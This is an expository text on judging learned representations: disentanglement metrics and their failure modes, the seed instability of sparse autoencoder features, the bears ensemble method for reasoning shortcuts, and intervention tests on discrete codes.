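Researchers who know the true factors of a data set often use a single score to summarize how well a code matches them. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers and found that 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine used $R^2$ and two used a family of metrics called DCI. They tested such metrics on encoders written as formulas instead of trained, so any misleading score had to come from the metric.

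| Metric | What it measures | When it is too high | When it is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Average correlation between factors and coordinates after one-to-one matching | Mixed coordinates with correlated factors, missing factors, random codes with few samples | One factor spread over several coordinates |
| DCI-D (the disentanglement part of DCI) | Whether each coordinate helps to predict only one factor | Mixed coordinates that greatly outnumber the factors | Mixed coordinates that keep all the information, with correlated factors |
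| $R^2$ | How well weighted sums of coordinates predict the factors | Mixed coordinates, if the aim is to show that they are separate | Some nonlinear codes with surplus coordinates |

Some of the errors were large. An encoder that had kept only one of ten factors got a perfect MCC score, because MCC is computed only over matched pairs. For linearly mixed coordinates, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates increased from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, even though the coordinates were still mixed.

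Pure noise reached an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. Joshi and colleagues therefore call MCC unreliable when the ratio of coordinates to samples exceeds about 0.1. Their own analysis suggests that the ratio is a poor guide, however. It puts the score of a random code at roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}$$

for *m* coordinates and *n* samples. This is 0.57 for 5 coordinates and 10 samples, but only 0.08 for 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples. Their other recommendation, to report the score of a random encoder with the same dimensions, doesn't depend on any threshold.

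They also show that no metric they tested detects when several factors jointly determine another. Suppose a lamp in the toy world lights up when exactly one of the two facts is true, and an analyst lists the key, the door and the lamp as three factors. A code with *a* and *b* contains all the information, but if the facts are fair, a linear probe gets an $R^2$ of 1 for the key and the door and 0 for the lamp. The average is 2/3, as if the code had lost a factor.

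The study doesn't cover discrete factors, so its numbers may not apply to codebooks. The warning about metrics that compare one factor with one coordinate still applies, because those metrics fail completely on the fair XOR.

### Does retraining give the same code?

Comparing models trained from several random starts requires no labels. The most extensive evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's internal activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed between runs. With 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared just 30% of their features. Training with a penalty on the total size of the activations gave more stable features than keeping a fixed number of the largest ones. Paulo and Belrose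 conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. In a synthetic example with known features, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features. So an unstable feature can be part of an arbitrary division of a reproducible subspace.

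Something similar can happen with discrete codes. If one run learns *a* and *b* and another learns *a* and *a* XOR *b*, both group the pictures identically, but only one pair of coordinates matches. Comparing only the coordinates would make half the code look like noise, so it makes sense to compare the groupings first and then the coordinates, each under the best matching.

If training were equally likely to find each of the three possible pairs of coordinates in the toy world, the chance of five runs all finding the same pair would be 1 in 81. Five matching runs are good evidence that the training procedure is biased toward one pair, but they don't show that this pair is the intended one. Marconato and colleagues make the same point about shortcuts. If a task has no shortcuts, all models that predict the labels perfectly must agree on the concepts, but models can also agree because they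 have all learned the same shortcut.

### Ensembles trained to disagree

Instead of waiting for different random starts to reveal an ambiguity, one can train models to look for it. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, do this for predictors with named concepts and known rules. Their method, *bears*, trains several concept extractors one after another. Extractor *t* maximizes

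$$\log p_t(y\mid x)+\gamma_1\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}p_j(C\mid x)\Big)+\gamma_2\,H\big(p_t(C\mid x)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct labels *y*. The second rewards concept predictions *C* that differ from the ensemble's average, and the third rewards uncertainty about the concepts. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the terms. In the driving example, one extractor might classify both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, while another classifies both as pedestrians. The car still stops when necessary with either extractor. Their average prediction is uncertain about these two concepts but confident about green lights, which both extractors classify the same way.

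A single network that predicts each concept separately can't represent this uncertainty. Suppose a label shows that exactly one of two facts is true, but not which. If the network gives each fact a probability of 50% and treats them as independent, it puts 25% on "both" and 25% on "neither", which contradict the label. An ensemble can average one extractor that reports the first fact with one that reports the second.

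The main test measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its concepts and their accuracy. One data set contained sums of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, chosen so that the sums determine only what 0 looks like. Another contained real dashcam images. The base predictor was DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with probabilistic logic.

| Test | Base predictor | Standard ensemble | *bears* |
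|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, combinations seen in training | 69% | 64% | 37% |
| Digits, new combinations | 87% | 77% | 38% |
| Driving | 84% | 79% | 58% |

On the digits seen in training, the base predictor got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits, so its confidence was badly misplaced. *Bears* was correctly uncertain about every digit except 0. The standard ensemble also had several members, but it made them differ without considering the task's rules, and it helped much less. However, *Bears* raised the calibration error for the sums from 2% to 9% on the digits seen in training.

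The uncertainty also shows which labels to collect. In a task with coloured shapes, asking about the most uncertain concepts raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 queries. Accuracy levelled off at around 75% when the queries were chosen at random or by the base predictor's own uncertainty.

Training time grows with the number of extractors, although 5 to 10 were enough in these experiments. In theory, covering every ambiguity may take as many extractors as there are mappings that fit the labels. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that NeSyDM, a newer method that trains a single diffusion model, is calibrated as well as *bears* or better.

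Codes without names would need a different measure of disagreement. Two VQ-VAEs trained to disagree could do so just by numbering the same groups differently. Comparing which pictures share a code would avoid that, but models with large codebooks could still disagree by splitting states differently.

### Changing a code and watching the result

Interventions, such as the code swaps by Tamkin and colleagues, test what a code does in one trained model. A claim about what the code means also requires evidence that the model uses the code when the thing it supposedly represents is present in the input.

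Suppose a researcher suspects that code 17 means danger. Inserting it in harmless situations and seeing the agent retreat would show that the code causes the agent to retreat. But the encoder might produce code 17 whenever the picture is dark, because most of the dangers in training appeared at night. To check this, the researcher also has to test the encoder on dark scenes without danger and bright scenes with it. Joshi and colleagues mention a metric for measuring the link from picture to code, T-MEX, which measures how selectively learned variables respond to changes in the true factors. None of the 62 papers in their review used it, and it didn't fully meet any of their four requirements for a good metric.

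Even tests in both directions can miss a mixed code. In the earlier code, *a* and *a* XOR *b*, opening the door in the picture changes only bit 2, and flipping bit 2 changes only the door in the reconstruction. Both results fit the reading "bit 2 means door open". The researcher can expose the mistake by setting bit 2 to 1, instead of flipping it, in different situations. This opens the door when there is no key but shuts it when there is one.

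If altering the code does not change the agent's behavior, the result is hard to interpret. In a Dreamer-style agent, the memory may already record, for example, that a door is open, and the policy may rely on the memory when the altered code contradicts it. The code may also record a fact that the policy does not use.

Positive results need a control because altering a code may create a combination that never occurred in training, and the agent's reaction to it may be unrelated to the code's usual role. If code 17 makes the agent retreat in 90% of trials and randomly chosen codes do so in 85%, the experiment has mostly measured how the agent responds to unusual inputs. Replacing the code with one from a real situation that differs only in the fact of interest reduces this problem, but finding such pairs again requires labels or control over the environment.
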